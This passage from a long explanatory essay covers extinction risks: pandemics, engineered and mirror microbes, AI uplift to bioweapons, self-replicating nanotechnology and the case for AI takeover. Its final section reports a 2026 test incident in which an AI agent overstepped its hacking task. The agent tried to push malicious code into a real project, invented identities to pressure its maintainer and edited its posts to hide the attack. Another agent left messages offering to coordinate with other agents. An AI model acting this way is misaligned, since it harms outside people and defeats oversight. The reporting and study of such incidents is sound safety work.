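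Isolation protects people only while it lasts. The journalist Madeline Drexler (2002) reports in *Secret Agents* that when influenza reached the Alaskan village of Brevig Mission in November 1918, it killed 72 of the 80 residents within five days. Nobody survived in the nearby settlement of York. People in remote places often have less immunity because they have been exposed to fewer diseases. But American Samoa turned ships away and had no influenza deaths, while neighbouring Western Samoa let a ship dock and lost about a fifth of its people.

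The worst epidemics on record struck the indigenous peoples of the Americas after Europeans arrived with many diseases at once. By one estimate, about 90% of the population died over the following century. War and forced labour made the diseases deadlier, and some peoples disappeared, but millions of individuals survived. People's immune systems differ, and a small number of people resist even HIV because they inherited a mutation that keeps the usual forms of the virus out of their cells.

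People also change what they do when a disease spreads. SARS, a new disease that appeared in China in late 2002, infected about 8,000 people and killed nearly 800, but health workers stopped it by July 2003 without a vaccine. This was possible because most patients were not very infectious until they were plainly ill. A disease that kills quickly is easy to notice and isolate. A slower one can spread further before anyone notices, but it gives people time to find out how it spreads, and some of them time to get away. To kill everyone, a disease would have to reach nearly the whole world before causing much alarm, and then be fatal to almost everybody.

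### Bird flu and COVID-19

Experts in 2005 worried most about H5N1, a strain of bird flu. The microbiologist Hugh Pennington reported in the London Review of Books that it had infected 88 people and killed 51. He thought doctors were missing mild cases, but that the death rate was still about ten times that of the 1918 influenza. So far people had caught it only from close contact with chickens. In May the journal Nature ran ten articles on the risk of a pandemic, and its editors wrote that current efforts were "not commensurate with the threat", according to CIDRAP News' *Nature urges world to take pandemic threat seriously* (2005).

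Pennington had seen an earlier pandemic warning prove wrong. By the mid-1970s experts believed that influenza pandemics came about once a decade, so when an American army recruit died of swine flu in 1976, they thought one was due. President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. The programme stopped in December after some of those vaccinated developed a rare paralysis, and the pandemic never came. Virologists have since abandoned the idea of a ten-year cycle. Discover made the same mistake when it described the Earth as "ripe for another" great eruption.

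Pennington was more careful about H5N1, writing that it might start to spread between people and stay as deadly, spread and become milder, die out, or carry on as it was. As of 2025, the virus had carried on and still did not spread easily from person to person, although it had moved into American dairy cattle. Health authorities had by then counted nearly a thousand human cases since 2003, about half of them fatal.

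The COVID-19 pandemic was caused by a coronavirus. The World Health Organization estimates that about 15 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than would have died without it. That was roughly 0.2% of humanity, compared with between 1% and 5% for the influenza of 1918. World population kept growing during the COVID-19 pandemic. Zambon was right to call a pandemic inevitable, and a danger score of 3 out of 10 looks reasonable for COVID-19.

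COVID-19 also showed that most governments are bad at stopping a virus that spreads before people feel ill. But scientists had vaccines within a year, and several Pacific islands kept the virus out until most adults were vaccinated. People would presumably take more trouble to avoid a disease that killed nine patients in ten than one that killed about one in a hundred. Bostrom ranked natural disease low among threats to the species, which seems about right, though it is among the most likely ways for millions of people to die.

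### Germs that people make

Several events between 2001 and 2005 made engineered germs seem more plausible. Bostrom noted that a mousepox virus engineered in Australia had killed half of the vaccinated mice, so he could not assume that medicine would always keep up with weapons. Smallpox belongs to the same family of viruses, and he was alarmed that the researchers had published their results.

The anthrax letters of autumn 2001 killed five people and made 17 others ill. Anthrax does not spread from person to person, so the attack could not have caused an epidemic. It mattered because the sender seems to have been a scientist at the American army's biodefence laboratory. The FBI concluded that he was responsible, but he killed himself before any trial, and a later review found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove it. The Japanese sect that released nerve gas in Tokyo in 1995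 had also tried to use anthrax, but made no one ill despite having money and trained scientists.

In 2002 researchers in New York State announced that they had built a working poliovirus from its published genetic sequence. In 2018 a Canadian team reported doing the same with horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox. After that, eradicating a virus no longer ensured that nobody could obtain it again.

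The Guardian gave terrorism a danger score of 2 out of 10, lower than its score for a natural pandemic, while Bostrom thought engineered germs were more likely than natural ones to cause extinction. They were assessing different germs. The terrorism expert Ravilious interviewed talked about anthrax, smallpox and plague, which have killed people for centuries without coming close to killing everyone. Bostrom was imagining a hypothetical "doomsday virus" that would spread silently for a long time and then kill most of its carriers.

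Making a virus that could kill everyone would be much harder than copying a known one. Pennington wrote in 2005 that an influenza virus has only a handful of genes, but that they act together and on several human genes, so no laboratory test could show how deadly a new strain would be. A designer could not secretly test the virus on people, and it would keep mutating once it was loose. Strains that spread better would replace the original and might be less deadly.

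In 2011 Dutch and American laboratories altered H5N1 so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. Rees later cited this as a sign that a virus could become both deadlier and more contagious. But the ferrets that caught the altered virus through the air did not die of it, so the experiments showed only that it could become more contagious.

### The bet on a million casualties

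Rees had predicted on Long Bets, a website for public wagers, that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties within a six-month period starting no later than the end of 2020. He used "bioerror" to mean an accident that did as much harm as an attack. Casualties included the dead and people who needed hospital treatment. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker accepted the bet in 2017, with a $400 stake to go to charity.

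*Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees 2021), which the two men wrote together, sets out both positions. Pinker thought that doomsday predictions are easy to make and had so far all been false. He argued that few people want senseless destruction, that fewer still have the knowledge and discipline to engineer a dangerous germ, and that plots tend to fail because the plotters are incompetent or somebody talks. Rees replied that even one successful attack would be too many, and that a long run of good years proves little because rare extremes account for most of the risk.

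COVID-19 passed a million casualties well before the deadline. But the bet excluded natural pandemics, and nobody knew for certain whether the virus had come from an animal or from a laboratory in Wuhan, the Chinese city where the outbreak began. When the bet fell due in January 2021, most experts thought an animal was the more likely source. Pinker could have claimed his money, but the two agreed to wait before settling the bet.

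In 2022 Rees and Pinker agreed that Rees would win if two public health agencies, from a list of eleven, stated by the end of 2024 that a laboratory origin was more likely than not. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 579 forecasters answered a question with the same test and put the chance at 2%. In *Wuhan wager*, the science writer Ridley (2024), who believes the virus escaped from a laboratory, complained that such agencies were never going to commit themselves either way. None of the agencies did, and Pinker won.

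The result of the bet is very weak evidence about where the virus came from. Rees told Ridley that the odds had come to favour a laboratory origin, and Pinker put the probability of a leak at 0.6, so both men thought Pinker was probably about to win a bet he should have lost. In *Betting men*, a letter to The Spectator, Pinker (2024) agreed that his victory did not settle the scientific question.

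Scientists still disagree about the origin of COVID. In *COVID's origins*, a 2026 comment in Nature, 23 of the 27 original members of a World Health Organization advisory group wrote that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin. China had not given the group all the data it asked for. Weissman (2026), in *Bayesian Comparison of Covid Origins Hypotheses*, reached the opposite conclusion by estimating how likely each clue would be under each explanation. The clues included the city where the outbreak began, the failure to find an animal host and two features of the virus's genetic sequence. He called his odds crude, and anyone who judges the clues differently will get other odds. An infected animal from before the outbreak, or the Wuhan laboratory's full records, would be better evidence than another calculation.

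Even a confirmed leak would be weak evidence that a disease could cause human extinction, because Rees's bet concerned a million casualties, or about one person in 8,000. Someone could have taken his side of the bet and still agreed with him that a disease is unlikely to kill everyone.

### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, warned in the journal Science about *mirror bacteria*, which might escape most of the limits described so far. Many of the molecules of life can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves, but living things use only one form of each. Proteins, for example, consist of left-handed building blocks. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout.

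Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium. The viruses and microscopic predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also fail to detect it. The scientists feared that it could spread through soil and water and cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. Like the frog fungus, it would not depend on the species it was killing. Living on an island would give little protection, because birds or dust might carry the bacterium there. Variation in human immunity might not help either, if everyone's defences had the same weakness.

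Nobody can make a mirror bacterium yet, and the 38 scientists thought it would take at least a decade. The danger is still theoretical. A mirror bacterium could not digest most ordinary food, because the sugars and proteins in that food have the opposite handedness to its own. It would have to live on simpler nutrients that have no handedness, though the scientists thought it could find enough of them. Researchers can test part of the argument safely by exposing immune cells to individual mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce.

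The warning had an effect unusually early. Some of its signatories had been working towards mirror cells and stopped. Scientists met in Paris, Manchester and Singapore during 2025, and UNESCO's bioethics advisers recommended a worldwide moratorium. The remaining dispute is over which research to restrict. Mirror molecules may make good medicines because the body breaks them down slowly, and some chemists do not want a ban on mirror organisms to stop research on these molecules. A moratorium would be close to the relinquishment that Joy proposed in 2000, but almost nobody would lose much money from this one.

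### How AI changes the risk

Pinker argued against Rees by multiplying the number of people able to make a dangerous germ by the fraction who would want to. If a million people had the skill and one in ten million such people tried each year, there would be about one attempt a decade. If AI gave ten million people the skill, there would be about one a year. Rees, like Joy, had long worried that more people would gain the skill.

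RAND reported in 2024 that, in an early test, the language models then available did not measurably change the risk of a biological attack. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, also published by RAND, argued that models could already guide a motivated user in developing biological weapons, and that the usual tests were not measuring this properly. In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic added safeguards to a new model because it could no longer rule out that the model would meaningfully help people with basic scientific training develop such weapons.

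Several of the leading companies test their models for biological knowledge that attackers could misuse, and GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* examines what the results imply about the real danger. Laboratory work differs from answering questions because much of it depends on manual skill. In the summer of 2025, researchers gave 153 beginners a series of laboratory tasks in a randomised trial. Those who could use AI were no more likely to complete the core tasks than those who had only the internet. That is reassuring about the models of mid-2025, but later ones are much more capable, and researchers would need to repeat the trial with each generation.

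Design is a separate question from access. In September 2025 researchers in California reported the first working viruses whose entire genomes an AI had written. The viruses infect only bacteria and may be useful against antibiotic-resistant infections. But the result weakens one old reason for reassurance, that nobody could predict how a virus's genes would work together.

If more people learned to copy known germs, there would be more disasters of the kind Rees bet on, but the risk of extinction would rise much less, because known germs leave survivors. Vermeer and his colleagues at RAND began sceptical that AI could wipe out humanity, but judged pandemics a plausible way for it to do so. They thought that several engineered diseases together might kill nearly everyone they infected, but that some communities would cut themselves off once they knew what was happening. Killing those people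 would require going after them, which a machine pursuing its own goals might be able to do, unlike a terrorist who had caught the disease.

Detecting outbreaks sooner would improve defence most. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) drew on exercises in which American officials faced an imagined AI-assisted virus, and recommended better biological surveillance and early warning. Laboratories can already find viruses in sewage before many patients reach a hospital, but most look only for known ones. A system that also flagged unfamiliar genetic sequences would help most against a disease that spread for months without symptoms. It would also give remote places like the Samoan islands time to close their harbours.

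## Whether self-replicating nanotechnology could destroy the biosphere

In 2002, Bostrom ranked first the danger of a weapon the size of a bacterium that would eat living matter and turn it into copies of itself. Nobody could build such a machine then or can build one now, and the danger has almost disappeared from estimates of extinction risk.

Eric Drexler described such machines in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. They rely on *molecular manufacturing*, which means building things by mechanically moving reactive molecules into chosen positions where they bond. Chemists normally mix molecules in a liquid and let them collide at random, but Drexler wanted to bring them together with conveyors and arms far too small to see. The arms would sit inside a *nanofactory*, a desktop device that would take in cheap molecules and make whatever a computer file describes. Drexler calculated that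 it could make a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds (less than three hours), according to *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), a review by the charitable funder Open Philanthropy that uses a newer name for the technology.

### Release, war and accident

People feared three disasters, one of which was that somebody would deliberately release self-replicating machines. Bostrom thought the machines might eat, poison or burn the biosphere, or block out sunlight, and that everyone would be vulnerable until somebody built a defence.

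An arms race between states could be disastrous even if no machine ever escaped. Drexler thought that nanofactories could double their own number in under 10,000 seconds. At that rate, a country that started with one would have a million in about 56 hours, if it could supply the power and materials. It could then use them to make drones, or centrifuges for enriching uranium. A rival a few days behind might never catch up, so each side would have a reason to arm quickly and to strike first. Bostrom cited an argument that this would be less stable than the nuclear stand-off. But nobody has shown how such a war would kill everyone.

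Bostrom worried less about grey goo, the accidental spread of self-copying machines, than about deliberate misuse. Engineers could avoid self-copying altogether, keep the machines in sealed containers, make them depend on a chemical that does not exist in the wild, or design them so that almost any copying error would stop them working. But he thought a government might want a weapon slightly out of its control, to frighten an enemy.

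### A biosphere eaten in three hours

In April 2000, a month after Joy's essay appeared, Robert Freitas, a researcher at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, published the first detailed calculation of how fast this could happen. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, assumed a machine of about 70 million atoms, weighing 1.7 × 10^−18 kg, that could copy itself in 100 seconds. The carbon in all living things would be enough for about 1.2 × 10^15 kg of these machines. The number of doublings needed, n, satisfies

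1.7 × 10^−18 × 2^n = 1.2 × 10^15

which makes n about 109. At 100 seconds each, 109 doublings take three hours. (Freitas got just over two hours, because in his formula the parts of an unfinished copy start work at once.) For more than half of that time, all the machines together would weigh less than a kilogram.

The same arithmetic applies to bacteria. The fastest can double in about 20 minutes. At that rate, one bacterium would need about 100 doublings, or a day and a half, to outweigh the largest mass Freitas's machines could reach. Bacteria have not done this in billions of years because they run out of food, poison their surroundings and get eaten. The calculation therefore shows what unlimited copying would do, and the argument is about what would limit it. Drexler worried that machines made of tougher materials might escape the limits that hold bacteria back.

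### Food, distance and heat

Freitas examined several limits on self-replicating machines. Rock contains far too little usable energy, so the machines would have to get their energy from plants and animals. Some designs also needed much more sulphur than living things contain, and collecting it could make copying up to 41 times slower. Wind would take about a month to carry the machines around the world from one place. An attacker could cut that to about six hours by releasing them at 10,000 evenly spaced sites.

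Heat is harder to avoid. Freitas assumed that making a kilogram of machines would release about 100 megajoules, several times the energy in a kilogram of wood. If the machines worked too fast, they would boil or burn the biomass they were consuming. The table gives his figures for the last doubling, when the machines would consume the remaining half of the world's biomass.

| Warming of the Earth's surface | Shortest time for the last doubling |
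|---|---|
| 4°C | 20 months |
| 19°C | 4 months |
| 92°C (water boils) | 12 days |
| 219°C (wood may catch fire) | 3 to 4 days |

Fast machines would therefore be easy to detect, and slower ones would leave time to respond. Very slow ones might never destroy the biosphere, because plants would grow back. Freitas estimated that the machines would have to eat between 0.4% and 10% of all living matter each year to outpace regrowth.

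His figures are less reassuring about the early stages. In his example with 19°C of warming, heat does not slow the copying until the machines weigh about 50 million tonnes, which they could reach in under three hours. The remaining doublings take about seven months, but defenders would spend those months fighting machines that were already everywhere. This assumes the attacker had spread the machines widely beforehand. Machines released at a single site would probably scorch the ground around them long before they reached that weight.

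The result also depends on the figure of 100 megajoules. Drexler thought a thousandth of that might be possible in theory, in which case the last doubling could take about 20 minutes without boiling water. Freitas knew of no design that could do it, and doubted that early machines would be much more efficient than living cells.

Freitas also considered machines that fed on things other than forests. Some might grow on methane from the seabed and then come ashore. Others might float in the air, powered by sunlight and built almost entirely from atmospheric gases, and multiply until they blocked the sun. This "gray dust" would threaten people as soot from a nuclear war would, except that it could replace itself. Freitas thought both kinds would be detectable early. He saw a more immediate risk in simpler machines that ate only asphalt or tyre rubber, but losing the roads would not cause extinction.

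Hal Finney, who later put nanotechnology on his own short list of threats, read the paper that May. In *Freitas on Gray Goo* (Finney, 2000), he thanked Freitas for bringing numbers to a debate that had too few, but still had "a number of concerns". Someone replying on the same mailing list made the more damaging criticism. He or she expected ordinary weapons built with nanotechnology, such as better fighter planes and mass-produced nuclear bombs, to arrive long before anything that could consume a forest, so humanity would have to survive those weapons first even if every number in the paper was right.

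Freitas's conclusion also held only if somebody had built the defences in advance. In their 2004 book *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, he and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle argued that building them would take significant effort, and that a ban on research would mainly stop the responsible people who might do it. That is a fair objection to Joy's call for relinquishment, but it assumes that somebody would break the ban and succeed.

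### Drexler and Smalley

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, thought the machines were impossible. In September 2001 he argued in Scientific American that putting every atom in its place would require "magic fingers". A machine would need many fingers to control all the atoms near a reaction, he said, but the fingers would themselves be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit into the space. The atoms they carried would also stick to them.

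Drexler answered in an open letter in 2003, and that December Chemical & Engineering News printed the whole exchange as *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003). Drexler said he had never proposed such fingers. Enzymes, the proteins that carry out reactions in living cells, build molecules precisely without them.

Smalley accepted Drexler's comparison with enzymes but replied that enzymes work in water, and nothing that works in water can make steel or a crystal of silicon. If Drexler's machines worked without water, they would need a kind of chemistry that nobody knew. Drexler said that they would work dry, and that holding molecules in the right position would prevent most unwanted reactions. Smalley thought that pushing two molecules together would usually produce the wrong reaction, and compared it to pushing a boy and a girl together, which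 does not make them fall in love. He expected only "a very, very short list" of reactions to work reliably.

Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, since Smalley was attacking something Drexler had not proposed. Only experiments could settle how long the list was, and in 2003 there were hardly any. Both men also had reasons beyond chemistry. Smalley feared that frightening stories would turn the public against his field, and he ended by accusing Drexler of having "scared our children". Drexler thought the United States must not let another country build nanofactories first.

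Neither man's argument settles whether grey goo is possible. A nanofactory that works on purified molecules in a dry, sealed box would not survive outdoors. Smalley's objection would not apply to a self-copying machine that operated in water, but such a machine would be much like a bacterium.

### How the replicator dropped out

By 2003 grey goo was in the newspapers. A member of the Royal Society's working group on nanotechnology recalled in Physics World that remarks by the Prince of Wales that year produced headlines about robots consuming the planet. The Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003) reported that many participants at an expert workshop thought self-copying robots were probably physically impossible.

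The full report, announced in July in the Royal Society's *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), was mainly about the danger of tiny manufactured particles to health and the environment. On molecular manufacturing, the working group had seen "no evidence of the possibility of such nanoscale machines" in the scientific literature, but it had not searched thoroughly. Open Philanthropy found that only two of the report's pages dealt with the subject, and that they cited little more than Drexler's exchange with Smalley, one paper Drexler had co-written and the opinion of a Harvard chemist.

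ETC Group (2004) objected that the Royal Society could dismiss self-replication only because it had treated nanotechnology and genetic engineering as separate subjects. This criticism looks stronger now, because a mirror bacterium, for example, would be a self-replicating machine built to molecular precision.

Drexler had meanwhile abandoned the idea of manufacturing with free-living replicators. In a paper published in June 2004, he and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, argued that such replicators were unnecessary. A nanofactory can make the parts of another nanofactory, as a machine tool makes parts for other machine tools, and neither can move around and gather its own raw materials. They still thought runaway replicators were physically possible, but only if someone designed one deliberately. This is a good argument against accidental release, but it doesn't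 address deliberate release, and an arms race would require only nanofactories.

### Why people stopped worrying

A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences reviewed molecular manufacturing in 2006 and identified no specific error in Drexler's calculations, but it would not rely on them to predict what molecular factories could do. In 2015 Open Philanthropy still knew of no generally accepted proof or refutation of the technology's feasibility, and most of the people it interviewed thought some form of it was possible in principle.

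Slow progress explains more. Drexler and Phoenix told Open Philanthropy that a dangerous version of the technology might arrive within ten years if people agreed on a route and invested heavily in it, but neither happened. The American government was spending more than $1.5 billion a year on nanotechnology, broadly defined, but almost none of it went to nanofactories, and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing had an income of $2,194 in 2013. Drexler blamed the persistent belief that the idea could not work, while the physicist Richard Jones thought the science was simply very hard.

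People who worried about extinction were also turning to AI. Respondents to a 2008 survey at an Oxford conference still gave nanotechnology weapons a 5% chance of causing extinction by 2100. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Nick Bostrom, May 4, 2015* (2015), Bostrom still found arms races and deliberately released replicators troubling but spent most of the interview on AI. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* reports an estimate by the researcher Ben Snodin that by 2022 about one person worldwide was working full time on strategy for advanced nanotechnology. ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) introduces the subject with an unstoppable disease, a nuclear war and an Earth covered in paper-clip factories.

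The last two explanations are hard to separate because AI advanced quickly while nanofactories did not. Both are good reasons to expect other dangers sooner, but they do not show that a nanofactory would be safe if anyone built one.

### Placing atoms in 2026

Freitas and Merkle spent more than twenty years working out in theory which molecular tools might build structures with atomic precision. The experiments they lacked have now begun. CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, builds with a scanning tunnelling microscope, an instrument that can detect single atoms. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025), which Freitas and Merkle co-authored, introduced the company's method.

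In 2026 the company's researchers added carbon to chosen sites on a silicon surface and removed single silicon atoms from it (*Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, 2026). The tool is a molecule that carries two carbon atoms as part of its structure. The carbon bonds to the silicon on contact, and its link to the rest of the tool breaks as the tool pulls away (Future Timeline, 2026). The tool therefore does not have to release an atom that sticks to it, which was one of the difficulties Smalley raised.

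The company's work settles part of the question of feasibility. Smalley had doubted that anyone could do complex chemistry with "only dry surfaces and a vacuum", and the company has done some simple chemistry that way. Somewhereville's *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, a page on the website of one of the company's principal scientists, presents the work as settling the whole question, but the list of reactions is still short. *Teaching Atoms to Bond*, a forum post about the work, reports that most of it took place at 4 degrees above absolute zero.

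The microscope is also too slow. Even if it could place one pair of atoms every second without a mistake, it would need more than a year to place the 70 million atoms of Freitas's smallest replicator, which he had assumed would copy itself in 100 seconds. At that rate, placing the atoms in a kilogram of carbon would take about 8 × 10^17 years. Nobody has designed the replicator either, and a machine that needs extreme cold and a vacuum could not work outdoors.

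### Whether AI brings the danger closer

AI may help most with a different route, in which Drexler wanted to start with proteins and DNA, which fold themselves into shape in water, and use them to build stiffer machines later. Ventura (2026), in *Engines of Creation at 40*, points to AI that designs proteins and to laboratories where software and robots plan and run experiments, though he still calls the nanofactory a long-term goal. Jones doubted in 2014 that anyone knew how to get from soft machines to hard ones, and designing better proteins does not by itself solve that problem.

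Snodin guessed that advanced nanotechnology had a 20% to 70% chance of being possible and a 4% to 5% chance of arriving by 2040. He called the second guess unstable, and it is the probability of the technology, not of a disaster. 80,000 Hours notes that automated research could bring the date much closer, but that AI capable of this would transform the world anyway. Concern about nanotechnology has therefore returned mostly as concern that a superintelligence could invent such tools and use them against people.

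Most people who have studied the field expect some warning. 80,000 Hours suggests one sign would be companies forming to pursue the technology. That has already happened, as CBN Nano Technologies goes back to Nanofactory Corporation, which was operating by 2008. A more useful sign would be a machine that copied itself, even slowly, at room temperature and from unpurified materials.

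## Whether machines could take over

Around 2000, the phrase "robots take over" covered two different events. In one, which Hans Moravec expected and looked forward to, machines succeed humanity as children succeed their parents, and people die out. In the other, which Bostrom warned about, a machine built for a useful purpose kills everyone because its makers gave it the wrong goal. Most other people pictured the robot rebellion of the films and joked about it.

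### Heirs, accidents and jokes

Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, predicted that robots would push people out of every essential role by working better and more cheaply, then added, "Rather quickly, they could displace us from existence." He was not very alarmed, because he thought of the machines as "mind children" made in our likeness. He wanted people to give them every advantage and to bow out when they had nothing left to contribute. Until then, "tame" superintelligences might keep people in a comfortable retirement, but the future would belong to "wild" ones that nobody controlled. In *Superhumanism*, Platt's profile of him, Moravec asks whether anyone really wants thousands more years of the same human soap opera.

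Some transhumanists felt the same way. When Joy's essay came out in March 2000, Smith (2000), in *The Future Doesn't Need Us*, warned readers of the Extropians' mailing list that many of them would disagree with Joy's view that people could and should prevent the end of humanity. Smith expected an overwhelming majority of people to side with Joy.

In Bostrom's example, people tell a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. The machine could do this without being angry or even conscious. It treats solving the problem as the one goal that everything else must serve, although the people wanted the solution for the sake of something else. More computing power always makes the answer a little more certain, so the machine never has a reason to stop.

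Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, wrote more about this problem than anyone else at the time. In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) he argued that people who expect robots to rebel and people who expect them to be kind both wrongly assume that machines have human feelings by default. Evolution gave people resentment, ambition and love for their children. A machine would have none of these unless its makers put them there, so they would have to build in concern for people deliberately. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) he proposed that a superintelligence should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had become the people they wished to be, and only where those wishes agreed. This would avoid fixing the morals of 2004 permanently, but Yudkowsky presented it as a goal without a design for achieving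 it, and nobody knew how to compute what humanity would want.

Moravec told the Guardian in April 2005 that the machines would "share our goals and values", according to *Robots and Volcanoes* (2005), a blog post that reproduced his entry. He did not explain why they would. If Yudkowsky was right, this was the hardest part of the problem, and Moravec's optimism depended on it being solved without deliberate effort.

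Bostrom's machine was dangerous because it did what somebody had told it to do. The jokes about robots concerned a different danger. Powell and Martindale had treated robots as boring in 2000, and users discussing a mock survival guide in Slashdot's *Defend Yourself in the Imminent Robot Rebellion* (2005) suggested robot insurance and an electromagnetic pulse.

### The argument in four steps

The case for worrying about a takeover has four premises, each of which assumes the ones before it.

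1. Machines come to exceed people at most of the things that give people power.
2. Their goals, or their ways of pursuing them, conflict with what people want.
3. They gain the means to act in the physical world.
4. People cannot correct them in time.

Together these lead to a takeover. Extinction needs a fifth step, in which the machines kill everyone or let everyone die. If p1 is the chance that the first premise is true, and each later p is the chance of that step given all the earlier ones, then

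P(extinction) = p1 × p2 × p3 × p4 × p5

If each step has a probability of 80%, the combined probability is about 33%. At 50% each it is about 3%, and at 10% each it is 1 in 100,000. Moderate disagreements about the steps therefore produce an enormous disagreement about the total. The steps also depend on one another. A machine far cleverer than people would get what it needed more easily and be harder to correct, so expecting very capable machines is a reason to raise the later probabilities too.

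### Whether machines will exceed us

Moravec based his dates on a calculation about the eye. A thin layer of circuitry in the retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. In *Rise of the Robots*, a 1999 article, Moravec estimated that a good program needs at least 100 computer instructions for each detection, or a billion a second in total. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as that circuitry, so matching the whole brain should take roughly 100 trillion instructions a second. A personal computer of 1999 was about a million times too slow.

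A millionfold increase takes about twenty doublings, and computers were then doubling in power for their price every year. Moravec allowed thirty or forty years and expected a freely moving machine with human intelligence by 2040. In 2005 he gave the Guardian a date of 2050. The newspaper rated the chance of superintelligent robots within 70 years as "high" and gave them a danger score of 8 out of 10, the same as global nuclear war, although Moravec's entry did not discuss danger.

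The hardware arrived early, when single chips passed 100 trillion simple operations a second in the late 2010s, close to the twenty years that the doublings implied. As of December 2026, AI systems have proved long-open theorems and often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. The 2040 forecast now looks too late for intellectual work.

Robots have developed more slowly than Moravec predicted. He expected small robot vacuum cleaners, which reached the shops in 2002, but also person-sized robots that could do almost any simple chore by 2010, and few homes have one even now. He also got the order wrong. He thought robots would first move about, then learn from experience, then imagine the results of their actions, and finally reason abstractly. Instead, programs trained on text learned to reason before any robot could reliably tidy a kitchen. Moravec had already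 explained why this might happen. Seeing and moving evolved over hundreds of millions of years, so those skills are harder to copy than arithmetic, which people do slowly and badly.

He also said he would be proved wrong if machines still lacked some skill long after they had enough computing power. Housework is a possible example. But engineers have far less data about handling objects than about language, which is a simpler explanation than an ability unique to brains.

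Until recently the best objection to the first premise was that progress would stall. Brookings published a version in 2025, arguing that language models were no longer improving as fast as in 2022 and 2023 and that many researchers doubted they would lead to general intelligence. The models have since improved too much for that to be persuasive. A better objection is that the ability to solve problems does not by itself give a machine power. Brilliant people rarely run countries, and those who do depend on the cooperation of millions of others. The reply is that a company can run thousands of copies of a capable program at once, so we should compare the program with a large organisation whose members never sleep, rather than with one person. Whether such an organisation could take over depends on the other three premises.

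### Whether their goals will conflict with ours

The best objection to the second premise is that Bostrom's mathematical machine now seems oddly stupid. He wrote when people expected to program a machine's goals by hand, and a careless programmer might well leave something out. Today's models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and any of them could explain that a person who asks for a proof does not want to be killed to get it.

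A machine may know what people want and still do something else, and an incident in July 2026 gave some evidence of this. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well several models could break into a simulated computer network and retrieve a protected piece of data. It had given them access to the real internet and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5, made by Anthropic, took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol, made by OpenAI, took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) adds that the Mythos 5 actions came from nine of its 43 runs.

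In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project unrelated to the test. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to press one of them to accept the code. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. Another agent left public messages offering to work with agents on the same task, and later agents found and used what it had left. A maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting harm. The agents had no instructions for or against deceiving anyone.

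In its reasoning, Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as part of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the incident in a simulation to find out whether this was an honest mistake. On long tasks, software periodically replaces the model's record of its work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the internet was real. Then they either let the model carry on or asked it about the situation.

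After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. With an added section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 trials. With so few trials, the true attack rate could be from about 3% to 31%.

Mythos 5 often had bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, it concluded that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though plenty of human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid reason, and all of those they observed supported the conclusion that let the attack go ahead. They call this "motivated reasoning". A merely careless reasoner should sometimes have made mistakes in the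 other direction.

They then ran eight models through 100 other simulated hacking challenges to see how often each would try to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Developer | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
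| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

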